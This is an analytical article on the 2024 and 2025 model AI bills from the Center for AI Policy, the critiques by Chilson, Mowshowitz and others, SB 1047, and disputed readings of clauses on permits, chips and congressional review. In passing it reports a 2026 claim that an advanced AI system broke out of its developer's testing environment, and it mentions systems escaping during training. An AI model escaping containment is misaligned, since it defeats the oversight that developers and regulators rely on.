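To connect the drafters to the wider movement, Chilson writes that the 2024 bill, SB 1047 and their backers are all "closely tied" to effective altruist and longtermist money and organisations. Brendan Bordelon (2024) had already described such ties for Politico in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. He reported that the Center for AI Policy and the separate Center for AI Safety had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. He wrote that the groups drew money from organisations such as Open Philanthropy, financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Lightspeed Grants, backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

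The critics whom Bordelon described saw the talk of apocalypse as an insincere way to raise barriers for smaller AI companies and draw attention away from lost jobs and discrimination. Chilson, by contrast, thinks the fear of extinction is sincere. A person who believes that everyone may die has much less reason to compromise than a donor secretly protecting an investment, who might settle for a weaker law.

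Rich people and companies also paid for lobbying on the other side. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, another Politico report from 2024, described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch among those involved. A group's funding can show that it belongs to a network without showing that everyone in the network would have endorsed a particular bill. Chilson's article offers no evidence that other organisations had endorsed this one.

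Readers can check Chilson's account of the bill's powers against its text. His claim that a draft law shows how far its authors would go concerns motive, but the text is good evidence for it. He then extends that claim about motive to a whole faction, which requires evidence from outside the bill, such as statements by other groups. For this step, Chilson relies on money, affiliations and the example of MIRI.

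Green-Lowe's reply, a letter to the magazine, strengthened one part of the critics' argument. He wrote that it was "crucial that Congress swiftly passes" the bill and called the result a commonsense framework, which made it harder to defend the bill as an opening bid full of clauses the Center expected to trade away. He disputed Chilson's account of several provisions but did not suggest that the Center wanted anything less than the bill it had written.

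The bill also revealed less than Chilson implies. Bordelon's report, published before the bill, listed permits for high-risk systems, liability for severe harms and a power to pause AI projects among the policies the Center wanted. The founders had set out much the same programme in 2023. The full text added the prison terms, the limits on judges and the 20 per cent rule. Chilson's case is strongest where it rests on these details, because nobody could have predicted them from the Center's slogans.

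### From the model bill to SB 1047

In the summer of 2024 the Center's bill had no sponsor, while SB 1047 had passed the California Senate and was moving through the Assembly. Chilson notes this near the end of his article, and it explains why he discussed the two bills together. The federal bill was unlikely to become law that year, but he could use it as a guide to SB 1047, which might.

Chilson concedes that the language of SB 1047 is milder. The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers whose models exceeded a threshold of computing power or cost. He reads it as requiring those developers to prove in advance that their product could never cause critical damage, which he calls proving a negative to a hostile regulator. He counts more than 30 uses of "reasonable" and its variants in the bill and argues that the new division would decide what the word meant.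 He predicts that the division would probably hire people who thought like the bill's authors, and that they could block research they disliked or approve a plan and later punish the company for following it.

Chilson concludes that State Senator Scott Wiener and his co-authors had "hidden their authoritarianism" in vague language. He could not have concluded this from the text of SB 1047 alone, because "reasonable" is one of the most common words in American law and usually means nothing sinister. He needed another reason to think officials would read it harshly, and he had one in the Responsible Advanced AI Act. If people from the same network wrote down the powers they wanted when they didn't have to compromise, a reader might expect them to use vague powers in the same spirit.

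This argument has some merit, because when a law leaves a great deal to officials, it makes sense to ask who they will be and what they believe. Many people on the left would be just as suspicious of a vague policing bill that a hard-line police union had helped to write. But the argument assumes that the people who wrote the 2024 bill and those who wrote SB 1047 want the same things, and the two bills came from different organisations.

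Chilson's argument also counts both strict and mild bills as evidence of extremism, because it treats a mild bill as extremism in disguise. If the Center for AI Safety had wanted only modest rules and had written a modest bill, that bill would have looked just as suspicious on his reasoning. To tell a moderate from a disguised extremist, he would need other evidence, such as which amendments the backers accepted or what they said when the bill got weaker.

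### Who else used the bill

The 2024 bill became notorious among people who follow AI policy closely, but few published articles by its critics discuss it by name. Chilson's is the most detailed. Other sceptics made similar arguments, mostly from other evidence.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Thierer of R Street and Taylor Barkley, appeared in May 2024, a month after the bill. Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, and Barkley is Chilson's colleague at the Abundance Institute. The three accept that algorithmic systems can pose real threats, but argue that extreme rhetoric about AI can lead policymakers to adopt stringent rules that chill useful innovation. Their examples include essays and opinion pieces by Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Harari. In his July article, Chilson could point to a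 complete draft law, which this case had lacked.

One of the critics' examples complicates the link to effective altruism. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, called for an indefinite ban on AI and for national codes on automation that would be "politically difficult to loosen", which closely resembles the one-way ratchet in the 2024 bill. But his stated aim was to preserve economic security by keeping advanced AI out of many industries, which shows that people can favor rules that only tighten without any theory about the value of future lives.

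Weiss-Blatt came closer to using the bill in *2024* (2024), her review of the year for the technology site Techdirt. She estimated that the effective altruism movement had put $1.6 billion into groups concerned with existential risk from AI, and wrote that in 2024 their policy advocacy "became more authoritarian". Her first example was the Center for AI Policy, which she said wanted a strict licensing regime, a clampdown on open-source models, and civil and criminal liability for developers. Her entry on the Center does not name the bill.

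Her version of the argument is better than Chilson's in one way, because she lists proposals from several groups, including A Narrow Path, which proposed a 20-year pause, and a Center for AI Safety proposal to ban open-source models trained on more than 10^23 FLOP. If many organisations ask for similar things, the critic no longer has to assume that one small group represents the rest. But she also wrote that these groups sought to ban models that already existed, and not all of her examples support that. The Future of Life Institute, as she quotes it, wanted stringent regulation above 10^25 FLOP, not a ban. Her cautionary tales for the year were the European Union's AI Act and SB 1047, both of which legislators had actually voted on.

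Brian Chau made an argument similar to Chilson's in his newsletter, From the New World, but about *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 research paper that considered licensing for the most capable models. He called it a beautiful paper because, in his telling, people affiliated with effective altruism had reached an authoritarian conclusion independently. He asked readers not to comment that such a system would be unconstitutional. He agreed that it would be, but did not think this would stop its supporters, because he said passionate bureaucrats do not stop at the letter of the law. He thought Duffield's point that the courts would reject a permit system should make people more worried about those who proposed one.

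Chau's advocacy group, Alliance for the Future, concentrated on SB 1047. After the governor vetoed it, the group published a summary that described the Center for AI Safety as linked to the effective altruist donors Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tallinn. The Alliance's list of research includes a statement against a federal report on AI accountability, but nothing devoted to the Responsible Advanced AI Act.

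The sceptics have rarely mentioned the 2024 bill in their published writing since then. In 2025 From the New World attacked AI 2027, a forecast in which AI systems might wipe out humanity by 2030. For evidence about regulation, Chau used an estimate that a single federal reporting rule could require up to 1,140 hours of compliance work from a business. By 2026, writers at the Cato Institute, where Duffield worked when he denounced the 2024 bill, were criticising a Republican's 291-page draft AI bill, which they called a "kitchen sink" of internet and AI regulation.

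The argument about donors has also continued. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. The report put spending by a network centred on Moskovitz's philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, at $5.9 billion. That is more than three times Weiss-Blatt's total for 2024, though the two figures may not measure the same things.

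In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in Reason's February and March 2026 issue, Chilson (2026) argued against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The magazine's summary of the article calls the book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress".

Other writers still look for a movement's real aims in draft legislation, which now includes bills with sponsors. The Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'*, a 2026 newsletter article, discusses a moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. One condition for lifting it is that the federal government review and approve AI products before their release. The article calls this condition the "real policy ambition" of the coalition behind the bill.

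## The case for the bill as a reference point for Congress

The Center's staff defended the 2024 bill by arguing that Congress needed to see a complete written proposal, whatever it decided to do next, and that nobody else had produced one. They never disowned the bill or called it a bluff. Several readers who shared the Center's fear of AI disasters agreed with their argument but still objected to a good deal of the bill's text.

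### A text to work from

In the spring of 2025 Green-Lowe called the model legislation the most important document the Center had written. He wrote that it was a "proof of concept" and gave policymakers a "concrete reference point" for discussing improvements and trade-offs. He was appealing for donations at the time, with about a month's money left, so he had reason to present the Center's work in the best light. But he also compared the bill with what senators had published, and that comparison is easier to check than his praise.

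Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal released a one-page framework for regulating AI in September 2023 but had not published a bill to go with it by the time Green-Lowe wrote. Mitt Romney and three other senators released a two-page framework in April 2024, the same month as the Center's bill, and turned it into a bill in December. That bill dealt with the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Green-Lowe complained that it did nothing about AI systems that might act against human values, or the danger that AI could upset the global balance of power.

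A one-page framework can leave out awkward questions. When the Center's staff showed congressional offices their bill, one of the most common questions was which Cabinet department would run the new agency. The staff studied how the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised and talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards. NIST was not a regulator and did not want to police AI safety. The Center concluded that the Commerce Department would have to create a new regulatory office, and Green-Lowe noted that Romney's bill proposed the same.

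The Center also discovered gaps in its own knowledge by drafting the bill. The 2024 bill let the agency require developers to carry insurance, an idea that Larsen, the Center's first director, had strongly supported. Green-Lowe later admitted that the Center had never worked out how much coverage to require, how large the deductible could be, or what would happen if one enormous claim bankrupted the insurer.

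The Center for AI Policy repeated its offer of "part or all" when it published the 2025 bill. On its work page, it added that it would gladly help an office write a compromise or split off a small portion, and that it did not mind whether its name appeared on the result. This makes its influence hard to trace. Green-Lowe reported that three congressional offices had accepted the Center's edits to their own bills, some of which would have strengthened a safety office or kept its officials financially independent. None of the three bills passed. He would not name the offices because that would have broken Washington etiquette.

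### A plan for the day after a disaster

Green-Lowe thought that strong AI legislation would come from a mass movement or from a "warning shot", an AI disaster small enough for normal government to survive but large enough to change what politicians would consider. His precedents were the Patriot Act after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Dodd-Frank banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, and the record welfare payments during the Covid pandemic. A mass movement would take years to build. He thought the Center was more likely to keep roughly the same influence and use it to improve whatever Congress passed after a crisis. Until then, he wanted congressional staff to find the Center's proposals "comfortable, serious, and well-understood".

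Libertarians will probably recognise this strategy from the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1982 that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas that are lying around.

Green-Lowe argued for preparing early mostly because an unprepared government would take too long to act. If the government decided tomorrow to halt advanced AI research, he wrote, it would not know who owned the advanced chips or who was leasing data centres. It would have to hire experts, get them to agree on standards and collect the data before it could order any company to stop, and he thought this would take at least several months. Some AI emergencies would move too fast for any government, and others slowly enough for ordinary legislation. The emergency powers were for the cases in between, in which a rogue system or a reckless developer might need a few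 days or weeks to do irreversible damage.

He also warned that officials without clear legal authority might do too much. They might hesitate while lawyers argued, but they might also panic and nationalise all advanced AI over a marginal threat. This is a good answer to critics of the emergency powers, because the bill should be compared with what a frightened government would improvise without it. But it does not justify every power on the list. The last clause allowed any other action the Administrator considered necessary, which also left a good deal of room for improvisation.

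Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and civil libertarians have complained ever since that few members had time to read it. A finished AI bill could pass just as quickly after a disaster, with the 20 per cent rule and the limits on judges still in it. But critics of the 2024 bill found those clauses within a day or so of its release, and they could not have done that with a bill that a few staffers wrote in the week after a catastrophe. Publishing a draft early makes a crisis law safer if people read it and the drafters listen to their criticism.

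The Center did not last long enough to try its plan. In July 2026 Rep. Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier AI. In the announcement, Rep. Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The bill had already been through an earlier draft, so the incident did not inspire it, but Houchin used the incident as a reason to act, much as Green-Lowe had expected politicians to do. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers and would allow emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risks. The Center's 2025 bill had similar features, but that does not show that the sponsors used it, since many people had proposed private audits and the Center had by then been mostly inactive for a year.

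### Did the Center want the whole bill?

In his letter to Reason on 8 July 2024, Green-Lowe had urged Congress to pass the bill "swiftly", which goes further than the discussion that "reference point" suggests. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), published sixteen days later, asked for much less. It acknowledged that the election and a short congressional calendar made major legislation difficult, and proposed three short measures on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers.

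The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) made similar requests the following January. It noted that federal law had dedicated protections for whistleblowers in aviation, securities and meat safety, but none for employees of AI companies. It also called for the companies that trained the most powerful models to write minimum safety plans and share them with the government but, like the earlier plan, did not call for permits.

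These statements are largely consistent, because the letter set out what the Center would have chosen and the action plans what it thought it might get that year. Advocates often ask for both, and the smaller requests overlapped with sections of the 2024 bill, so the offer of "part or all" seems to have been sincere.

The Center for AI Policy's descriptions of the bill to different audiences are harder to reconcile. In its launch release, the Center called the bill "sweeping". In the July letter, Green-Lowe wrote of "narrowly targeted rules" and a "commonsense" framework. A law can be both sweeping and narrow if it gives the government wide powers over a few systems. But in 2025, writing for possible donors, Green-Lowe said the Center's legal status left it free to push for "more radical proposals, like the ones in our model legislation". A critic may fairly point out that this differs from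 the commonsense bill described to readers of Reason.

By 2025 the Center for AI Policy was calling its rewritten bill "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, and also "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. Both descriptions can be true if Congress was discussing far less than was needed. The Center presumably wanted more than the bill contained, since it described the bill as close to the minimum.

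Green-Lowe limited his proposal to what he thought Congress would listen to. He thought a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than mandatory audits if governments could enact and enforce it, but he saw nothing the Center could do to bring that about. When a reader asked what might change this, he guessed that a moratorium imposed by the United States alone would take protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. He said a smaller movement might be enough if there were very credible evidence that Britain, the European Union and China would all join.

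Green-Lowe also wrote that the Center was not advocating a pause. It wanted the government to be able to impose one, and he recommended the bill to supporters of a moratorium partly because it would get the government to start collecting data and hiring analysts. Chilson was therefore right that the drafters saw shutting down frontier AI as a possible use of their law. But Green-Lowe's statements do not support the stronger claim that the Center meant to shut the industry down as soon as the law passed. They do suggest that the Center would probably have sought further measures if Congress had enacted the bill in full.

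### What changed in 2025

After Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress in November 2024, the Center rewrote its bill for them. Green-Lowe described the 2025 bill as more "Republican-friendly", with more work for private auditors and less reliance on bureaucracy and administrative law. The new version kept the main parts of the first but cut down several.

| Subject | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
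|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Duties began at 10^24 FLOP | Developers spending less than $1 billion on training were exempt, as were makers of narrow AI |
| Review before release | A government panel judged each application | Independent auditors checked the system, and a federal office reviewed the audit |
| AI chips | Anyone who bought, sold, gave away or moved a covered chip filed a form | Wholesalers reported if they sold at least 100 specialised chips in a quarter |
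| Private lawsuits | Injured parties could sue, with strict liability and punitive damages | Groups could sue if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
| Emergencies | The government could suspend permits, halt AI work and seize model weights | The government could still intervene, with compensation for innocent parties |

The change in scope was probably the largest. The rewrite exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Larkspur, the imaginary company that used 8,000 chips for 108 days, would have used about 21 million chip-hours, which comes to roughly $52 million at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. It could have trained nineteen such models before reaching the threshold. At the same price, $1 billion would buy about 6×10^26 FLOP, some 600 times the figure at which duties began in 2024. Because the exemption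 depended on the developer's total training spending, a large company with many projects might have passed the threshold without any single run of that size.

The 2025 bill gave auditors much of the work that the first version had given to government panels. Green-Lowe began his case for them by arguing that outside evaluators were in a weak position, because developers hired them voluntarily and could therefore limit their access. He wrote that most evaluators tested a preview model that lacked some of the final model's abilities, often in a hurry. If the law required an audit before release, an evaluator who was unhappy with the access could refuse to sign, and the developer would have to provide more access or delay the release. A developer would presumably still choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The new office, the Frontier AI Administration,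 could demand further safeguards or block the release if it was not satisfied.

This partly met the complaint about official discretion. An auditor's findings would have given the developer a definite basis for argument, but the government would still have made the final decision. It did not address Duffield's objection to prior restraint of any kind, because a developer would still have needed permission to deploy.

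The Center's descriptions of the rewrite mention permits only for deployment. If the Center had dropped the permits for training and for possessing weights, Larkspur could have finished its model without pausing to get a permit. That would have removed the most burdensome delay in the 2024 bill, but also one of its protections. The first bill's training permit was partly meant to prevent a system from escaping during training, which would happen before any auditor had to approve the system's release.

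The new chip rules almost completely addressed the critics' complaint by putting the duty to report on wholesalers. They would also have required the largest data centres to meet minimum security standards and check their customers' identities. Green-Lowe thought this would be enough to show the government who was accumulating chips and where the market was changing.

The liability rules also changed substantially. The hospital that lost $50 million in the earlier example could not have used the new right to sue, though it could presumably still have brought an ordinary negligence case. The federal government could have sued on the public's behalf over major security risks. Joint and several liability remained because the Center still feared that developers would leave risky work to small partners who could not pay for the damage. Green-Lowe now wrote of the "foreseeable consequences" of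 a developer's actions. This sounds milder than the 2024 text, which barred developers from arguing in their defense that nobody had foreseen the model's misalignment.

The emergency powers changed least, as far as the Center's descriptions show. Compensation would have mattered to a company that lost months of work through no fault of its own, but Chilson objected mainly to who could order the shutdown and who could stop it. Neither the Center's announcement nor Green-Lowe's account of the changes mentions the 20 per cent rule or the limits on judges. The bill's rule-making section still let the agency change the technical thresholds by regulation.

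No legislator had bargained with the Center over these changes, so the rewrite is the best available evidence of what it was willing to give up. It gave up the form for every chip and accepted a much higher threshold. It called what remained close to the minimum, so it evidently did not consider the form or the lower threshold in the 2024 bill essential. It is impossible to tell from the bill whether the Center had changed its mind about these provisions or only about what Republicans would accept, but Green-Lowe's description suggests that expectations about Republicans played a large part.

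### A serious draft at too high a price

In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz broke the 2024 bill down into eleven main ideas and strongly agreed with seven, which he described as the core of "any sane regulatory regime". He wanted the government to monitor the hardware, training, weights and deployment of frontier models, starting when models reached set levels of capability. He thought dangerous models should need precautions and a permit, and that the requirements should rise with capability until, at some point, nobody knows how to proceed safely and development stops. He also supported regular updates to the rules, criminal penalties for knowingly defying them, and protection for whistleblowers.

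He had doubts about the other four. He supported strict civil liability in principle but thought the bill set it about as high as a sane law could. He was less sure about giving the agency such broad discretion and the president such strong emergency powers, though he knew of no better alternative to either. He left open whether the agency should be a new one or an existing one.

Mowshowitz thought the argument was mostly about how much the rules would cost developers and how soon. He thought a good regime might eventually have to be expensive, but not yet in April 2024, and he warned that going too far too fast would backfire. The 10^24 threshold was his clearest example of a rule that would cost too much.

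He also complained that the bill often didn't specify what it would require of developers and left that to the agency. He objected most to the scoring system, because he did not want an official to grant a permit simply for meeting seven considerations out of ten. A company might spend heavily on chips and engineers, try to do well on every consideration, and still not know what would earn it a permit. He wanted Congress to turn more of the considerations into definite requirements that a developer could meet.

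Mowshowitz understood why the drafters had left room for judgement, since he thought companies could game any technical checklist. But he was asking for more rules in the statute, and good rules are hard to write for systems that do not exist yet. The drafters had faced the same problem and left it to the agency to solve.

He nevertheless concluded that the bill was serious and thoughtful, and that its publication had made a framework like it considerably more likely. He did not say that Congress should pass it as written, and he told readers who saw little catastrophic risk in future AI to oppose any version of it.

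### Too loose, too strict, too American

Jules Robins was more enthusiastic, writing in comments that Mowshowitz published in *RTFB* that he would be "thrilled" to see something like the bill become law, though the people put in charge would then have a lot more work to do. He worried most that the bill relied on senior officials who embraced its purpose, because so much of it depended on research and rules that did not exist yet. An indifferent Administrator could have followed every clause and achieved little. Robins also thought some of the penalties were too light for violations that might prove decisive. He accepted that the agency might overreach and thought better safeguards were possible, but he doubted that any framework could cope with so many unknowns without broad powers.

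The political professional Mowshowitz consulted raised a more practical problem, which was that a new agency has to find offices, hire managers and build an enforcement staff before it can do much, while an existing one already has them. Mowshowitz replied that a new agency might move faster, attract better people and develop its own culture. The Center's later inquiries suggest that neither choice was easy. NIST, the obvious existing home, did not want the job, and a new office inside the Commerce Department would have been a compromise between using an existing agency and creating a new one.

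Other readers commented on a copy of Mowshowitz's review that circulated as *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*. One thought the Center was right to write the bill it believed in, because a watered-down version would make the Center no different from any other lobbyist, while a serious one would be ready if disaster struck. Another found some penalties too weak and wanted a firmer stand against dangerous open-weight models. This commenter also thought technical experts should decide on licences, with judges only ensuring that the process was fair.

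The most damaging comment came from someone who liked many of the bill's ideas. The commenter counted at least 50 provisions that no federal law had ever contained, and suspected that there was usually a good reason why. Lawmakers can see what each new provision does if they try one or two at a time, but if they try 50 at once and the law fails, they won't know which ones were at fault. The commenter called the bill "highly unrealistic" as legislation and thought that enacting it would almost certainly do more harm than good. The count may be too high, but the objection doesn't depend on a libertarian view of AI. It also undermines the plan to keep the bill ready for a crisis, when Congress would have the least time to find out which provisions worked.

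One reader complained that the drafters had ignored other countries. If advanced AI really could kill everyone, the reader argued, slowing it down in one country would only change who built it, so the bill needed a plan for diplomacy. Someone replied that other countries often follow American policy. Green-Lowe answered more fully in 2025. He supported binding international agreements and thought they would be easier to negotiate once the United States had shown that it took safety seriously. He also expected the security rules to slow the flow of American technology to China more than the audits would slow American companies, but he offered no figures for either effect.

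The 2025 bill drew a complaint almost opposite to Mowshowitz's. In an online discussion with Green-Lowe, a commenter called it "overly prescriptive" and said that its definition of a frontier model relied in some cases on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The commenter argued that every model might one day exceed that threshold, and the law would then cover systems it was never meant for. Better algorithms might also make dangerous models possible with less computation, and the law would miss them. The commenter thought such details belonged in regulations that the executive branch could revise.

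Green-Lowe replied that the bill already allowed this. Its rule-making section let the Administrator change the technical thresholds and expressly mentioned improvements in algorithmic efficiency as a reason to do so. One of the agency's deputies would also have had the job of keeping the standards up to date. Green-Lowe was right about the thresholds, but the commenter had also complained that the methods of governance might go out of date. The bill offered less protection against that, because the agency could change the thresholds but would need Congress to replace permits and audits with something else.

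The drafters could not have satisfied everyone on how much detail to put in the statute. Exact requirements make developers' obligations clear but become outdated as the technology changes. Leaving the details to an agency lets the rules keep up, but it gives officials the discretion that worried Mowshowitz and alarmed Chilson. The Center put numbers in the text and let the agency change them, and it drew complaints from both sides.

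### Did the bill hurt its own cause?

Jeremiah Johnson charged that the drafters were so incompetent that they would set back AI regulation in general. Mowshowitz suspected that critics say things like this about every bill in the hope of making them true. The political professional's praise for the drafting is decent evidence against the charge of incompetence, although it comes from one unnamed reader whom Mowshowitz chose.

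A well-drafted bill can still do political damage, so the professional's opinion does not settle that part of the charge. But congressional offices kept meeting the Center's staff after the bill came out. Green-Lowe reported regular meetings with senior aides and said that several offices had invited the Center to submit proposals for the annual defence and spending bills. He also believed that the Center had helped to shift press coverage from the movement's donors to its policies. All of this comes from his appeal for money, and some of the donors he had hoped for had already turned him down. Still, it would be surprising if so many offices had remained willing to work with the Center after a bill that had disgraced it.

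The best evidence for Johnson's position is Chilson's use of the bill against SB 1047 three months later. Chilson could not have made that argument nearly as well without a full text to quote. Nobody has shown that the argument persuaded any legislator to vote against SB 1047. The California legislature passed SB 1047 that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September after lobbying from many sides, including members of California's congressional delegation.

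## Disputed readings of the bill's text

In his letter to Reason, Green-Lowe challenged Chilson on whether the 2024 bill regulated weather forecasting, whether open-source projects had to track their users, and how long the Administrator could shut down the industry without the president. He left much of Chilson's list of complaints unanswered, including those about the chip registry, the agency's funding, and the clauses on Congress and the courts. Letters to magazines have to be short, so his silence on these points is not a concession.

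| Subject | Claim in Reason | Reply by Green-Lowe | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | The agency would govern it | The bill exempts it | Typical weather models were too small to have any duties; a high-concern one would have needed a short form |
| Open source | Projects must identify and track all users | No application fees, and fair treatment | Untrue of small projects; close to the truth for high-concern ones |
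| Shutdown by the Administrator | Six months | Two months, unless the president approves | Probably two months |
| One unregistered chip | Moving it is a crime | None | The bill required a form; the crime is plausible but would probably depend on the person's state of mind |
| Congressional Review Act | The bill tries to exempt the Administrator | None | Overstated: Congress kept its veto, but the 20 per cent rule weakened it |

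### Weather forecasting

Chilson wrote in Reason that the agency would govern AI systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". According to Green-Lowe, the bill "explicitly exempts" weather models.

The bill lists weather forecasting as an example for the fast track, an application form of less than two pages. Fast-track applicants are still applying for a permit, which the agency can refuse, so "explicitly exempts" misdescribes the clause. The mistake was easy to make. Mowshowitz, who had the text in front of him, also summarised the list in *RTFB* as saying that specialised systems "are exempt".

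But the fast track mattered only to systems that would otherwise have needed a full application, and weather models were far from needing one. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023 and which beat the leading conventional forecasts on most measures, took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's AI chips. Even at the chips' theoretical maximum speed, that training would have used about 2×10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the level at which the bill's duties began. The bill would initially have put GraphCast in Tier 1, where its developers would not have had to file anything.

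Green-Lowe was right about the practical result, but not for the reason he gave. Chilson's claim would have been true only for a much larger weather model, or one with some dangerous ability besides forecasting. The Center's 2025 rewrite exempted makers of narrow AI outright, as Green-Lowe had said the first bill did.

### Open-source projects and their users

Chilson also claimed that open-source projects "must somehow verify and track the identities of all users" and make sure that each user had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false. He pointed out that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly to them.

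Neither point answers Chilson. A project with a fee waiver may still have to find out who its users are. Fair treatment comes closer, but a regulator can treat an open project fairly and still ask it the same questions about its users that it asks everyone else.

Green-Lowe could have answered better by pointing out that most open-source projects would not have needed a permit. The considerations about users' identities and tracing applied only to permits for high-concern systems, so a hobbyist who trained a small model could have published it without knowing who downloaded it. Judged by computation alone, even Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of its day, would have been in Tier 2, where developers would have had to register and test their models but not identify anyone.

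Chilson's reading was nearly right for high-concern models. A developer that kept the weights private would have had to show the agency how well it knew its customers' real identities and how it limited access to people with permits, while one that released them would have needed a plan for tracing the system's use. The word "must" is too strong, because the agency would have scored these as considerations, and the bill forbade automatic determinations against open models. But Mowshowitz, who supported the permits, could not see how a high-concern model with public weights would ever pass.

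He also mocked the rest of the open-source section, summarising it in *RTFB* as the question of whether a so-called open-source system might be acceptable if it was not actually open source. The phrase Chilson quoted about a pro-social interest fits that description, because most programmers would not call a system open source if its developer screens each user for good intentions. The Center seems to have been offering developers a controlled form of release and calling it open. It could have defended that as a reasonable compromise, but Green-Lowe's letter gave the impression that open projects could carry on much as before, which was not true of the largest ones.

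### Two months or six

Chilson wrote that the Administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months "on his own authority". Green-Lowe answered that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Neither quoted the clause. Mowshowitz's walk-through in *RTFB* covers only the emergency that the president could declare, which could last up to a year.

The two-month and six-month figures may both come from the bill. Perhaps the Administrator could act alone for two months and continue to six with the president's approval, and Chilson reported the longer period without the condition. This is a guess, but it fits Green-Lowe's wording, which implies that the powers could last beyond two months if the president agreed. Green-Lowe is probably right, since he was the bill's main drafter and was correcting a number that any reader could look up. His correction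 matters because "on his own authority" was the alarming part of Chilson's sentence.

A two-month shutdown would cost Larkspur, a hypothetical company with 8,000 chips, about $29 million in computing time at $2.50 per chip-hour. Green-Lowe did not dispute that one official could order such a shutdown, and he defended the power as "a reasonable precaution for true AI emergencies".

The bill also seems to cite the wrong section for these powers. One paragraph of Section 6 protects "the emergency powers granted by Section 11", but in Mowshowitz's walk-through Section 11 deals with appeals and the emergency powers are in Section 16. Most likely, someone renumbered the draft and missed the reference. A court would probably have worked out what Congress meant.

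### One unregistered chip

According to Chilson, anyone who moved "even one covered microchip without the required form" would have committed a crime. He quoted the bill's list of covered acts, which included giving a chip away and transporting it, so the bill almost certainly required a form for small transfers.

The criminal part is harder to confirm. None of the felonies and misdemeanours that Mowshowitz lists in *RTFB* concerns chips, but he says he skipped other crimes in the bill because they seemed standard. One misdemeanour he does list, recklessly failing to meet the bill's requirements, could perhaps have applied to someone who knew about the form and ignored it. Chilson may instead have meant a separate offence.

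The severity of the chip rule would depend largely on what prosecutors had to prove. Federal law already makes it a crime to wilfully carry more than $10,000 in cash out of the country without reporting it. If the chip rule also required wilfulness, a student who posted a graphics card to a friend would have had little to fear. If prosecutors did not have to prove any knowledge or carelessness, the rule would be as harsh as Chilson's description makes it sound.

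The registry's reach would also depend on which chips it covered, and Mowshowitz complained that he could not tell. This mattered to ordinary buyers because some consumer products also contain powerful chips. The American export rules of October 2023 restricted sales to China of the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that cost about $1,600. If the agency had used the same threshold, the registry would have included many people who bought the card to play games at home. The 2025 rewrite removed the problem by requiring only large wholesalers to report.

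### How much of a check Congress would have kept

Chilson also claimed in Reason that the bill was meant to exempt the Administrator from the Congressional Review Act. Congress passed that law in 1996 and by the spring of 2024 had used it to cancel 20 rules, nearly all soon after a new president took office.

Chilson misdescribed the clause on early effect. It would have let the Administrator skip the 60-day wait for an urgent rule, but Congress could still have cancelled the rule afterwards.

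Existing law already lets the president waive the wait, and it lets an agency put a rule into force at once if the agency finds good cause to skip the usual public comments. The bill would have moved the president's power to the Administrator, which is a smaller change than an exemption. Mowshowitz defended the clause as reasonable in context, partly because he thought a court could review whether the security risk was real. He may have been wrong, because the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing any "determination" made under it, and the bill described the Administrator's decision as a determination under that Act. A company could still have sued over the rule itself, but probably not over the decision to skip the wait.

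The 20 per cent rule is harder to defend. The Act does not define "substantially the same", so agencies mostly have to judge for themselves which rules they may reissue. In 2017, for example, Congress cancelled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. Another law still required the Commission to have such a rule, so it had to consider what Congress had objected to and change that. In 2020 it issued a looser rule that required less detail.

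The bill would not have required the agency to consider Congress's objections. If Congress had cancelled a rule with a $1 million fine because it thought the whole rule was a mistake, the agency could have reissued it with an $800,000 fine.

Mowshowitz conceded this point to Chilson almost completely. He accepted the drafters' premise that two rules can look alike and still differ in substance, especially in a fast-moving field, but he thought the clause was an abuse of that premise and should be removed. He also noted that the clause on early effect made it worse, because the reissued rule could have taken effect immediately. In *RTFB* he proposed instead requiring an agency to tell Congress when a new rule might resemble a cancelled one, so that Congress could quickly reject it again or let it through if circumstances had changed.

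The clause also cited the wrong section. It defined "substantially the same" for the purposes of section 802(b)(2) of title 5, which only sets a date for counting deadlines. The ban on reissuing rules is in section 801(b)(2). A judge would probably have overlooked the error because the bill quoted the right phrase, but it slightly weakens the case for the praise Mowshowitz's acquaintance gave the drafting.

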